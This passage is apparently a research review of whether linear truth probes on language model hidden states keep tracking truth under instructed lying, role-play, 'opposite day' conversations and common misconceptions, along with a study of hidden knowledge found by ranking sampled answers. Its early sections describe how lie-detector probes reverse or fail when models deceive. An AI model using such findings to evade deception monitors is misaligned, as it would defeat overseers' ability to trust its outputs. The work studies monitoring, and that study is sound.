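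Good performance in truthful contexts does not rule out such a reversal. In a simpler version of the game with Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu compared two probes trained under different prompts. Both were perfectly accurate on trials with allies, but on the same trials with rivals, one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986. Ying and colleagues found a similar reversal in a broader collection, where a probe trained on what they call expectation-inverted lying had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary kinds of truth.

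Training on truthful and deceptive contexts together is only a partial solution, because it requires correctly labelled examples of the model deceiving someone, which are unlikely to exist if nobody has caught it yet. In Jayabahu's game, the mixed probes also had about twice as many training examples, and they may have detected a copy of the bit from the prompt. Copying is a less likely explanation in a variant where the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. There, mixed probes on an instructed Gemma model stayed at chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, much later than a copied bit became readable. But none of the models Jayabahu tested reliably deceived rivals in this variant.

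The mixed direction also had little effect on behaviour. Pushing the reward-trained Gemma model's hidden states along it made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful.

### Instructions to deceive

A researcher can also tell a model to lie. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* compared a neutral prompt with an instruction to be deceptive and assess each statement incorrectly. On plain factual statements, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 97% to 10%, and that of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct from 98% to 16%. Other models followed the instruction less well. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct still answered 60% correctly, and Mistral-7B 92%. Gemma-2-2B scored close to 50% on most kinds of statement, which could mean it gave almost the same answer every time.

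For Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, linear probes could predict the instructed answer from the hidden state just before it, whether the prompt was neutral, truthful or deceptive. The researchers infer that the factual signal survives and that later layers change which answer comes out. This is plausible, but the probes don't establish it, because the researchers trained them separately for each prompt, with the instructed answer as the label. Under the deceptive prompt, that label is the opposite of the truth for every statement, so a probe would do equally well whether it had found a direction for truth or one for the coming answer. One could distinguish the two by training a probe under the neutral prompt and testing it under the deceptive one. An AUROC near 1 for truth would mean that the probe still tracked truth, and one near 0 would mean that it tracked the model's answer.

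The paper also measured how much the instruction changes the hidden states, using sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into a small number of active features. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average features under the deceptive and truthful prompts differed most around layers 10 to 16. Under the truthful and neutral prompts they were almost the same, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. Because these averages mix true and false statements, they show that the instruction to deceive changes the hidden states, but not whether the model still separates true statements from false ones in the same way.

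### Role-play

Role-play leads a model to make false statements without any instruction to lie. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested its effect on a truth probe in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical characters and types, and collected statements that each would have believed but are now known to be false. Darwin, for example, would have believed that light travels through a luminiferous aether. They compared these with other false statements on the same topics, which the character would have rejected.

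A prompt alone made the model identify as the character every time. The researchers also tried fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers, and a more thorough method called Open Character Training, which uses a written description of the character's voice and worldview. For comparison, they included emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, makes a model misbehave on other topics.

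They trained their probes on Marks and Tegmark's true and false statements and scaled the probe outputs so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1. They also presented false claims as the model's own, challenged them with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and recorded how often the model stood by them. In another test, they recorded how often the model relied on such claims when answering other questions.

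| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Rise in probe score | Stood by false claims | Reasoned from them |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-character answers | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The first two rows are about the characters' beliefs. For emergent misalignment, the probe score covers claims that deny historical atrocities or praise those responsible, while the other two columns cover a wider range of false claims.

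Ordinary fine-tuning and prompting both changed what the model said far more than they changed the probe's reading. The model's behaviour when challenged was consistent with this. In one example from Sturgeon and colleagues, the fine-tuned model, speaking as Darwin, asserted the false aether theory. When challenged, it stayed in character but withdrew the claim, saying the matter was beyond a naturalist's competence. By contrast, Open Character Training and emergent misalignment changed both the probe's reading and the model's behaviour.

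The probe may be responding partly to how plausible a claim sounds. After ordinary fine-tuning, the characters' false beliefs scored 0.43, so they must have scored about 0.38 before it, well above the average for false statements. The main readings came from statements in the user's message, but the results changed little when the researchers placed the statements in the model's own turn.

Even if the truth signal persists during role-play, a given probe may fail to detect it. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 answers from three models. Half were honest and half were given by characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted an answer as false if it contradicted the model's default belief, the answer that the ordinary assistant gives consistently when it has no incentive to lie.

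In the original data, the character prompt alone reveals which answers are false, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. When von Klinski and colleagues put the honest and false answers under the same character prompt, many of the eight published probes they tested failed. Three further tests suggested why. The first required the answer to 7 + 6 to be in square brackets and compared "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong format, with "[11]", which is wrong but in the right format. The second made the false answer more probable, and the third made it the character's private belief. Every published probe failed at least one of these tests. A new linear probe passed all three after training on elementary facts and on answers that conflicted with an instruction.

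### When the internal signal moves with the output

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) report larger changes in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B's hidden states at the words "Yes" and "No" after basic factual questions. Then they added a short exchange in which the user declared it opposite day and the model gave two wrong answers. The model's accuracy on general facts dropped from 99% to 12%, and the probe now scored wrong answers as more factual than right ones.

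This may be the same ambiguity as in Jayabahu's game, because in an ordinary conversation the true answer is also the expected one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day examples to the probe's training data, and found a direction that was consistent with and without the opposite-day prompt. But it still reversed in other conversations, including one they replayed in which the model enthuses about chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The model got 78% of questions about chakras right before that conversation and none right afterwards, when the probe also scored the wrong answers as more factual. The probe still worked on general facts, and the model was still 95% accurate on them.

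The changes depended on the role the model was playing. In a scripted argument between two copies of a language model about whether they are conscious, the probe's scores swung back and forth as the model took each side. Science fiction stories had much less effect, even one about a language model becoming conscious. The effect was weaker in the 12B version of Gemma 3 and small in the 4B version.

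Lampinen and colleagues interpret the reversals as role-play rather than a change in the model's knowledge, which fits how quickly the scores swung back during the argument. It is unclear why the reversals were so much larger than the shifts in the historical characters. One possible reason is that Lampinen and colleagues read the hidden state at an answer, where the expected response matters most, while Sturgeon and colleagues mainly read it at the end of a user's statement. Another direction may also have kept separating true from false answers throughout these conversations, as one did in Jayabahu's game. Training a probe on labelled answers from the conversations would test this.

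## A thousand answers to one question: knowledge the output does not show

The comparisons so far mostly gave each readout one or two answers to a question. Gekhman and colleagues collected about a thousand answers per question from the model itself and tested whether each readout scored the correct ones above the wrong ones. They wanted to know whether models store facts that their outputs don't reveal. Earlier studies had hinted that models do, but none had defined what that would mean.

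### A definition based on ranking

Take a question q with a set A of correct answers and a set W of plausible wrong ones. Correct answers can include several forms of the same name, such as "NYC" and "New York City". If a method S gives every answer a score, then

K(q; S) = number of pairs (a, w) with S(q, a) > S(q, w), divided by |A| × |W|

where a comes from A and w from W. K is therefore the share of correct–incorrect pairs that the method puts in the right order. The full definition averages this share over all phrasings of the question. A stricter measure, K*, is 1 if every pair is in the right order and 0 otherwise.

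K describes a model together with a scoring method, so the same model can have a high K under one method and a low K under another. External methods use only the probabilities that the model gives to tokens, while internal methods can also use hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if, for some internal method I,

average K under I > highest average K under any external method + Δ

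where Δ is a margin for chance differences. In the experiment, Gekhman and colleagues set it with a significance test at the 5% level.

### The Volvo B58

One of their questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus from Volvo Buses, but "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma-2-9B gave these scores to six candidate answers:

| Answer | Correct? | P(a given q) | Length-normalised | P(True) | Probe |
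|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈0 | 0.041 | ≈0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 = 0.375 | 2/8 = 0.25 | 5/8 = 0.625 | 8/8 = 1 |

Two correct and four wrong answers make eight pairs. Under P(a | q), "Volvo" scores higher than every wrong answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" scores higher than none. Length normalisation gets one more pair wrong because it raises "BMW Group" just above "Volvo". P(True) does better, but it gives "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score, and K counts a tie as a failure (AUROC would count it as half a success). The probe orders all eight pairs correctly.

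The probe's highest score is only 0.465, so a rule that accepts answers above 0.5 would reject all six. This doesn't affect K, which depends only on the order of the scores. But K can change a lot with the choice of candidates. If the only answers were "Volvo" and "BMW engines", all four methods would have a K of 1. Sampling candidates from the model helps because it produces the wrong answers the model is most likely to give.

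### Collecting and scoring the answers

The questions came from EntityQuestions, a dataset built from entries in the Wikidata database. Gekhman and colleagues chose four relations (a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label and a book's author) because the answers are hard to guess and easy to grade. They tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions each.

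For each question, the researchers took the model's greedy answer, which picks the most probable token at every step, and 1,000 random samples. The database's answer was missing from these for 64% of questions, so they added it. They then used a larger model from another family, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, to judge which answers were correct. They checked its judgments against 1,080 answers labelled by hand and estimated that it was right more than 99% of the time. Simple string matching would have missed most of the correct answers, because they were often written differently from the database entry.

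They trained a linear probe on 2,000 separate questions that the model had answered correctly by greedy decoding. For each question, they used the correct answer and one wrong answer, which they got by sampling with more randomness. Without this pairing, most of the right answers would have come from questions the model knew and most of the wrong ones from questions it didn't, so a probe might have learned to recognise familiar questions instead of correct answers. The precaution is reasonable, but they didn't test whether it made a difference.

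### How large the gap was

The probe had a higher average K than all three output scores in each of the 12 combinations of model and relation. The relative gap between the probe and the best output score, which was always P(True), averaged 40%. It was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama, so the 40% average implies about 49% for Mistral. Gekhman and colleagues don't know why the models differ so much.

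They also used the scores to choose one answer from the thousand. These are the resulting accuracies:

| Answer chosen | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy answer | 22.1% | 18.8% | 22.7% | 21.2% |
| Most frequent sample | 23.7% | 19.7% | 22.6% | 22.0% |
| Highest P(a given q) | 23.6% | 20.0% | 23.2% | 22.3% |
| Highest probe score | 25.4% | 22.0% | 23.7% | 23.7% |
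| Highest probe score, database answer added | 34.5% | 33.9% | 27.6% | 32.0% |
| A correct sample whenever one exists | 44.2% | 38.9% | 49.8% | 44.3% |

The probe raised accuracy by 2.5 points over the greedy answer and by 1.4 points over the highest P(a | q). Gemma gained least, although its gap in K was the widest. This can happen because K counts every pair, while accuracy here depends only on which answer ranks first. The comparison leaves out P(True), so an output score might have produced the same gain.

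*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) suggests that the practical benefit may be small in newer models. It tested Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B on four sets of factual questions, including EntityQuestions, with ten attempts at each question. Choosing the attempt with the highest probe score did about as well as taking a majority vote. This isn't a replication, because the models reasoned before answering and the probe read the hidden state just before the answer instead of after it.

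### Right answers the models never produced

For 56% of questions, all the sampled answers were wrong. When Gekhman and colleagues added the database answer to these sets, the probe often ranked it above every wrong candidate. This happened in 9% of all questions, or about one in six of those with no correct sample. With the further condition that P(a | q) was below 1%, the figure was 7.2%. (The Volvo question isn't one of these cases, because "Volvo" was among the samples even though "Volvo Buses" was not.)

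An answer with probability p is missing from 1,000 independent samples with probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. That is 37% for p = 0.001 and 5% for p = 0.003, so most of these answers probably had a probability well below 0.003. Luck is unlikely to explain the probe's success, because the samples for questions about spouses contained roughly 200 distinct answers on average, and a random ordering would rarely put the right one first.

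Another explanation is that the probe partly learned what a database answer looks like. In training, every correct answer was a greedy answer that matched the database entry, while every wrong answer came from high-temperature sampling, which tends to produce odder text. The answers added at test time may have looked tidier than the others. One could check this by adding a wrong answer from the database, such as another author's name, to each set and counting how often the probe ranks it first.

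### Why ranking within a question is stronger evidence

Suppose a readout detects only whether a question is easy. It gives every answer to an easy question a score of 0.9 and every answer to a hard one 0.2. Suppose also that we have ten answers to an easy question, nine of them correct, and ten to a hard question, one of them correct. The AUROC over all 20 answers is 0.90, but K is 0 for both questions because correct and wrong answers to the same question have tied scores.

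Real probes pick up information of this kind. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes on hidden states at the end of a question to predict whether a model would answer it correctly. Probes trained on a different model's hidden states often did about as well as probes trained on the model's own. The models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of factual questions, so a sign that one would succeed was also a sign that another would. When the researchers kept only the factual questions on which two models differed, probes trained on a model's own hidden states did about 5% better.

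*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found a similar contrast in models that run the same layers repeatedly. Surface features of the text predicted correctness across questions about as well as hidden states did, but the hidden states still carried a signal when two answers to the same question were compared.

Every pair in K shares a question, so a scoring method can't raise K by detecting how hard the question is. It is also harder to rank a right answer above hundreds of plausible wrong ones than to recognise that one answer is wrong. But differences between the answers, such as how famous a person is or how neatly a name is written, can still affect K.

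### Could another output score match the probe?

The definition requires the internal score to beat every possible external score, but the experiment included only three. The probe sets a lower limit on what the hidden states contain, and the three output scores likewise set only a lower limit on what the output contains. For example, the experiment did not include a weighted combination of the three scores fitted on the 4,000 labelled answers used to train the probe, and the P(True) prompt contained no solved examples.

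For the last layer, a matching output score must exist in principle. Suppose a linear probe on the normalised hidden state z has weights that combine the unembedding rows, w = Σ c(v) u(v), with coefficients c(v) that add up to zero. Then

w · z = Σ c(v) log P(v)

because the softmax denominator cancels, as it does in the logit difference. Vocabularies contain far more tokens than z has coordinates, so such coefficients normally exist for any w. A linear probe on z after the answer is then a weighted sum of the log probabilities of possible next tokens, and counts as an external score under the definition. The identity doesn't cover earlier layers, and Gekhman and colleagues used whichever layer did best on a separate set of questions. Still, it means that the comparison is really with the output scores that people would think to use.

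Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, argue that most supposedly hidden knowledge is already in the logits. They asked Qwen3 models whether 1,200 conclusions followed from stated premises. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, answered "YES" every time, so its accuracy was 50%. But its logit difference had an AUROC of 0.887, and changing a single threshold raised accuracy to 81%. A probe reached an AUROC of 0.964. In the 8B model, the two AUROCs were nearly equal, at 0.980 for the logit difference and 0.989 for the probe.

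Their main explanation, a badly placed threshold, can't account for the gap in K, which depends only on how the answers are ranked. The relevant comparison is AUROC, where the probe's lead fell from 0.076 to 0.008 as the models grew. But the premises in that test contained everything needed to judge a conclusion, while EntityQuestions requires the model to recall a fact. The probe's lead was larger, at 0.118, on short puzzles about an ant's position on a grid, which the 0.6B model could only partly solve.

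Villuri and colleagues also had models write their own conclusions. Ten visible features of the text, including its length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did. The models often failed by writing fragments, so these features would probably predict correctness less well when the answer is a short name. They would still be a useful baseline for the thousand-answer test.

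Threshold problems are a bigger concern for *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025), which found that probes were more accurate than the options Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B chose. A fixed preference for one option letter could lower a model's accuracy even if its logits still contained information about the right answer.

Rewording a question can also produce correct answers that the original wording misses. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reworded questions up to 30 times. Among questions that a model answered correctly under some wordings but not others, the median share of successful wordings was 17% for a Gemma model and 13% for a Llama model. Gekhman and colleagues' definition of knowledge averages over all wordings of a question, but they used only one wording per question to save computing time.

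Reasoning before the answer helps too. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini-2.5 Flash and Pro and Qwen3-32B on the same four relations. With up to 100 samples per question, more questions had at least one correct answer when reasoning was on. Part of the benefit came from extra computation alone. When they replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy with one sample rose from 45.7% without reasoning to 55.4%. Recalling related facts also helped. A model may therefore be able to produce an answer that is missing from 1,000 direct samples if it reasons first.

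### Generating an answer and verifying it

In the Volvo example, Gemma almost never generates "Volvo Buses" but gives it a P(True) of 0.98. This mismatch between two output readouts is an instance of the generation–verification gap, also called the generator–validator gap. *RankAlign* (2025) measures the gap by comparing the scores a model gives the same candidate answers when generating and when verifying. For Gemma-2-2B and questions about categories, such as whether a poodle is a mammal, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.76.

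A model can verify a fact by choosing between two tokens, whereas generating it means finding the answer among everything the model could write. Verification also seems to require less training. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on sentences stating invented facts, such as a cure for a fictional disease. The models learned to verify the facts before they could generate them, and later training on unrelated facts damaged generation more than verification.

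Davidson and colleagues found the same order in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, using share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could do neither task on the least documented events, could only verify on better documented ones, and could do both on the best documented ones. The obscure books and products in EntityQuestions may often fall into the middle group.

A model that reliably confirms correct answers can also accept wrong ones. When Davidson and colleagues changed the answer in the training sentences, the models generated the new answer but confirmed both it and the old one. P(True) has a similar weakness in the Volvo example, where it also gives "BMW Group" a score of 0.98.

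Part of the difficulty in generating an answer is producing its first token. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave 16 models the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. On English questions whose answers had at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. Random tokens lowered accuracy. Because the correct token gives away part of the answer, the researchers also compared it with wrong starts of the same type and prior probability. The models continued the correct one more confidently. Giving the correct token fixed about two thirds of errors when that token had been the model's second to fifth choice, but under a third when it had ranked below the thousandth. Answers that never appear in a thousand samples may often resemble the second group.

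Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in a different paper also called *On the Tip of the Tongue*, found that the right first token was often readable in the middle layers, but another token scored higher at the output. In most of their models, strengthening the right token to the level typical of successful answers made it score highest in most failures. Yet most of the full answers remained wrong. The Volvo samples also suggest that the first token isn't the only obstacle, since Gemma sometimes wrote "Volvo" but never followed it with "Buses".

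### What larger models add

Gekhman and colleagues stopped at nine billion parameters because generating, judging and scoring so many answers takes a lot of computation. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, studied 13 models, up to GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, without using hidden states. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it after reading the Wikipedia text that led up to it. They counted it as known if the model could answer four questions about it, two in each direction. For example, one question might be where Oasis played their first show, and its reverse would be which band played its first show at that venue.

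The strongest models encoded 95–98% of 2,150 facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall 26–34%. With reasoning, the figure fell to 11–12%. Some of this gap comes from the definitions, because a model needed to pass only one of two tests to count as encoding a fact and all four to count as knowing it. The Wikipedia text may also help a model guess, although the researchers tried to choose facts that the text didn't give away. Calderon and colleagues suggest that apparently hidden knowledge may be recall that depends on context, so a model that fails to produce a fact under one prompt would produce it under the right one.

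The evidence on scale is mixed. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that the model had not encoded fell from 85% at 1B parameters to 23% at 27B, but recall failures became more common. Sok and colleagues found that the first token corrected 40–50% of errors in all their models, including those with 70B and 72B parameters, except the three weakest. *UQ* (2025) reports that on hard questions, models' ability to validate answers grows faster than their ability to produce them. These results suggest that generation still lags behind other signs of knowledge in larger models, but P(True) might capture all of the difference. None of these studies compares a probe with P(True) on many answers to the same question. Researchers could do so with open models such as Gemma 3 27B or Qwen3-32B, whose hidden states are available.

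## Common misconceptions and ordinary questions

Models often fail on obscure questions, like those in EntityQuestions, because the right answer was rare in their training text, but they can fail on common misconceptions because the wrong answer was frequent. Cho and colleagues found a large gap between probes and output scores on misconceptions, but not on ordinary questions.

The experiments used 11 models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to Qwen2.5-14B, though many tests covered only some of them. The misconceptions came from TruthfulQA. Three other datasets contain more ordinary material: SciQ (science exam questions), CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) and FEVER (factual claims to verify). The fifth, HaluEval, pairs correct answers with invented ones. Each model read a correct and an incorrect answer from the dataset rather than writing its own, and the probe used the hidden state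 at the last token. No question appeared in both the training and the test data.

These are the AUROCs on TruthfulQA for the four models in the main comparison:

| Readout | GPT-2 | GPT-2 Medium | Mistral-7B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Token entropy | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 0.54 | 0.61 | not reported | not reported |
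| Linear probe | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

The two entropies measure how uncertain the model is about what to write. None of the output scores does much better than guessing, and neither does contrast-consistent search, which uses the hidden states but no labels.

Reviewers had worried that the P(True) implementation might be broken. Cho and colleagues therefore ran it again on Qwen2-7B, with 500 examples from each of four datasets, and compared it with labelled centroids:

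| Readout | TruthfulQA | SciQ | FEVER | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.477 | 0.952 | 0.931 | 0.925 |
| Labelled centroids | 0.929 | 0.967 | 0.963 | 0.914 |

The centroids lead by 0.45 on misconceptions but by at most 0.03 on SciQ and FEVER, and P(True) is slightly ahead on CommonsenseQA. The paper's abstract states without qualification that the correctness signal "is not expressed in outputs", but an appendix limits this claim to misconceptions, and the second table supports only the limited claim.

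The two tables also give different P(True) scores for the same model on TruthfulQA, 0.64 and 0.477, and Cho and colleagues don't explain why. The second run used a smaller sample and one prompt template for all four datasets. Sample size is unlikely to explain the difference, because with 500 answers chance typically moves an AUROC near 0.5 by less than 0.03. The prompt's wording is the most likely cause. If so, a better prompt might raise the score above 0.64 and narrow the gap further. A score of 0.477 is too close to 0.5 to distinguish from guessing, though Cho and colleagues interpret it as a sign that the model's confidence runs opposite to correctness.

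### Why misconceptions defeat output scores

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is a dataset built around "imitative falsehoods", its term for false answers that are probable given a model's training text. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest of several GPT-3 models gave a true but unhelpful answer about mirrors being made of glass, and the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

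TruthfulQA contains 817 questions written so that some people would get them wrong. Of these, 437 remained after questions that the largest GPT-3 consistently answered correctly were removed. The other 380 were written in the same spirit but not tested on the model. When the probabilities of true and false reference answers were compared, no model did significantly better than guessing, and larger models did worse than smaller ones.

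To check whether the questions were hard for some other reason, such as odd phrasing, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia or common sense. Larger models did better on these versions. Rewording the original questions without changing their meaning made little difference to the scores. Both results suggest that the models had learned the misconceptions themselves.

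This explains why the probability of an answer is a poor guide here. Measures of uncertainty fail for a related reason. To compute semantic entropy, Cho and colleagues sampled five answers, grouped those with the same meaning, and calculated

SE = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

where p(c) is the share of answers in group c. If all five answers promise seven years of bad luck, SE is 0, exactly as it would be if all five correctly named Canberra as the capital of Australia. If three answers say one thing and two another, SE is 0.67. The measured averages were 0.060 for correct answers and 0.115 for incorrect ones, so the models were slightly less settled when wrong, but both values are close to 0. Semantic entropy is also poorly suited to this test, because it mainly describes how settled a model is on a question, while the test compares a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question.

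P(True) is the probability a model assigns to "True" when prompted to judge whether an answer is correct. It may be high for a misconception that the training text often presented as fact. On most science questions, the most common answer in the training text is also the true one, so P(True) gives good results.

Not every model shows this contrast. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), LLaMA-2-7B-chat labeled answers "correct" or "wrong", with solved examples in the prompt, and was right 63% of the time both on TruthfulQA and on eight other datasets. Newer models also do much better on the misconceptions. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) reports that current models approach the human score on a 2025 version of TruthfulQA that offers one correct and one incorrect answer. The large gap may be specific to fairly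 small models from a certain period.

### Groups that only labels reveal

Cho and colleagues found the separation in a small subspace of the hidden states, which they identified with partial least squares (PLS). Where principal component analysis looks for the direction of greatest variance, PLS looks for the direction that varies most closely with the labels. If y is 1 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones, it chooses the w of length one that maximises the covariance between w · h and y. With equal numbers of each,

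Cov(w · h, y) = ¼ w · (μ⁺ − μ⁻)

so the first PLS direction is simply the line between the two labelled centroids. To find the next one, PLS removes the part of the hidden states that the first direction accounts for and repeats the search on what is left.

The published scores match this formula. When Cho and colleagues scaled every coordinate to the same spread, centroids in the full space had AUROCs between 0.72 and 0.91, and a single PLS direction had identical scores to three decimals in all nine models. Without the scaling, the AUROC for centroids on GPT-2 fell to 0.47, probably because a few coordinates with very large values dominated the average.

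Using eight PLS directions instead of the full space raised the centroid scores by 0.057 on average. In most tests, performance peaked at two to eight directions and declined with many more. Cho and colleagues conclude that the signal for correctness has two to eight dimensions. But the number of PLS directions that help isn't necessarily the number of dimensions in which a model encodes truth. In the earlier worked example, truth has only one dimension, but a centroid direction estimated from 100 statements tilts towards topic, and a second PLS direction would let a probe correct the tilt.

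Another of their tests supports this interpretation. They trained a small set of directions so that swapping the values along them between a correct and an incorrect answer would reverse a classifier's verdict. In each of five models, a single direction came within 0.011 of the best result achieved with any number of directions.

In Qwen2-7B's eight-dimensional subspace, assigning each answer to the nearer labelled centroid gave an AUROC of 0.913, and logistic regression gave 0.910. Using two centroids per class lowered the AUROC to 0.886. The correct answers therefore seem to form one cloud and the incorrect answers another, differing mainly in position. The clouds still overlap a good deal. If the scores are normally distributed, an AUROC of 0.913 means the two classes' average scores are about 1.9 standard deviations apart, slightly too close for the combined distribution to have two peaks.

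Plots don't reliably show how well the classes separate, even when labels determine the axes. In three-dimensional plots of the PLS directions, the GPT-2 models had the clearest visual separation but the lowest AUROCs.

Cho and colleagues tried five label-free features on three models. The best, the length of the hidden state, reached an AUROC of 0.62 on Mistral-7B. These low scores fit the explanation that truth accounts for little of the variance, but they are weaker evidence than they seem, because most of the features measure how unusual a hidden state is. One feature, the distance to the nearest cluster centre, would be about the same for correct and incorrect answers even if they formed two perfectly separate, equally tight clusters, so its AUROC would be 0.5. The low scores for contrast-consistent search on the two GPT-2 models are better evidence that correct and incorrect answers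 are hard to separate without labels, because that method does try to sort answers into true and false.

### Steering and erasure

Cho and colleagues repeated their steering experiment on five models besides Qwen2-7B. Moving the hidden states from the negative to the positive end of the learned direction lowered the error rate on TruthfulQA by 2.8 to 10.0 percentage points. The effect was smallest in Gemma-2-2B, where a random direction raised the error rate by 3.1 points, so the result for that model is weak. The researchers scored each answer by whether it shared more words with the correct or the incorrect reference answers, so a direction that only made the model say "no" more often could look like an improvement.

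Two methods were also used to try to remove correctness from the hidden states. One searches for the projection that most damages a linear classifier, and it lowered the AUROC to between 0.48 and 0.51 in five models. The other removed one predictive direction at a time. After 32 rounds, probes on Mistral-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2-7B still had AUROCs between 0.72 and 0.75. Those scores are hard to reconcile with a signal confined to eight dimensions, though most of the signal may be concentrated there.

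### What TruthfulQA's correct answers look like

The probes may have learned how TruthfulQA's authors tend to write correct answers, rather than truth. Namjoo and colleagues tested how well writing style alone separates correct answers from incorrect ones. They described each answer by six features: how many negations it contains, whether it starts with one, how often it hedges, its length, its average word length and the variety of its words. Logistic regression on these features separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.715, without using the questions or any language model.

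Most of this came from negation. The word "no" appears in 195 correct answers and 49 incorrect ones, and "nothing" appears in 61 correct answers and none of the incorrect ones. This is natural in a dataset about misconceptions, because the true answer to a question about a superstition is often that nothing happens. Without the two negation features, the AUROC was 0.592.

Cho and colleagues' centroids on GPT-2 scored between 0.72 and 0.78, so writing style could explain most of that model's result. The six features can't explain scores above 0.9 in larger models, but hidden states may contain subtler cues. Namjoo and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B chose the correct TruthfulQA answer 83% of the time without seeing the question. Some of that accuracy may come from real knowledge, since many of the answers can be judged true or false without the question.

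Cho and colleagues ran two controls for style, but neither deals with negation. A probe that used only answer length had an AUROC of 0.54, and balancing the lengths lowered the main result by just 1.3%. But length is a minor cue in TruthfulQA. Namjoo and colleagues found that leaving out word count lowered their AUROC by only 0.005.

For the second control, Cho and colleagues trained a probe on the original answers and tested it on paraphrased answers to new questions, and it scored 0.926. But the paraphrases only added a phrase such as "To be precise," or "Simply put," before the same answer. An answer that began with "Nothing" still contained that word, so the test can't separate correctness from negation.

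Namjoo and colleagues put the rival explanation to a more direct test. They had a language model write 131 new questions about misconceptions, with the usual style reversed. The true answers were short positive statements, and the false ones were longer, hedged and negative. They then trained linear classifiers on TruthfulQA using the hidden states of nine models and recorded how often each one preferred the true answer. (The six-feature classifier never did.)

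| Classifier | Trained on all of TruthfulQA | Trained on the cleaned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.7% | 45.0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 42.7% | 63.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 43.5% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.8% | 63.4% |

The cleaned version contains 476 of the 790 question pairs, chosen so that the six features barely predict correctness (AUROC 0.528). Random subsets of 476 pairs gave Llama only 24.2%, so the smaller size doesn't explain the improvement. Five of the nine classifiers trained on the full dataset did worse than guessing. On another 131 questions with naturally written answers, all nine scored between 53% and 68%.

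This is strong evidence that style affects classifiers trained on TruthfulQA, but it doesn't show that they learned nothing about truth. A classifier that uses both will score below 50% if the style cues are strong enough and favor the wrong answers. The test also isn't an exact check on Cho and colleagues' probes, because Namjoo and colleagues averaged the last layer's hidden states over all tokens for models like Llama, whereas Cho and colleagues used the final token, and usually a middle layer in the larger models. Running both the original probes and P(True) on the cleaned dataset would show how much of the gap remains.

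### Transfer to other datasets

A probe that had learned truth in general should also work on ordinary questions. Cho and colleagues give a range of 0.39 to 0.66 for transfer from TruthfulQA to other question sets. A breakdown by dataset is somewhat more favourable to Qwen2-7B, but its probe still lost much of its accuracy:

| Readout on Qwen2-7B | SciQ | CommonsenseQA | FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
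| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.953 | 0.897 | 0.934 |
| Probe trained on TruthfulQA | 0.676 | 0.682 | 0.720 |
| P(True) | 0.952 | 0.925 | 0.931 |

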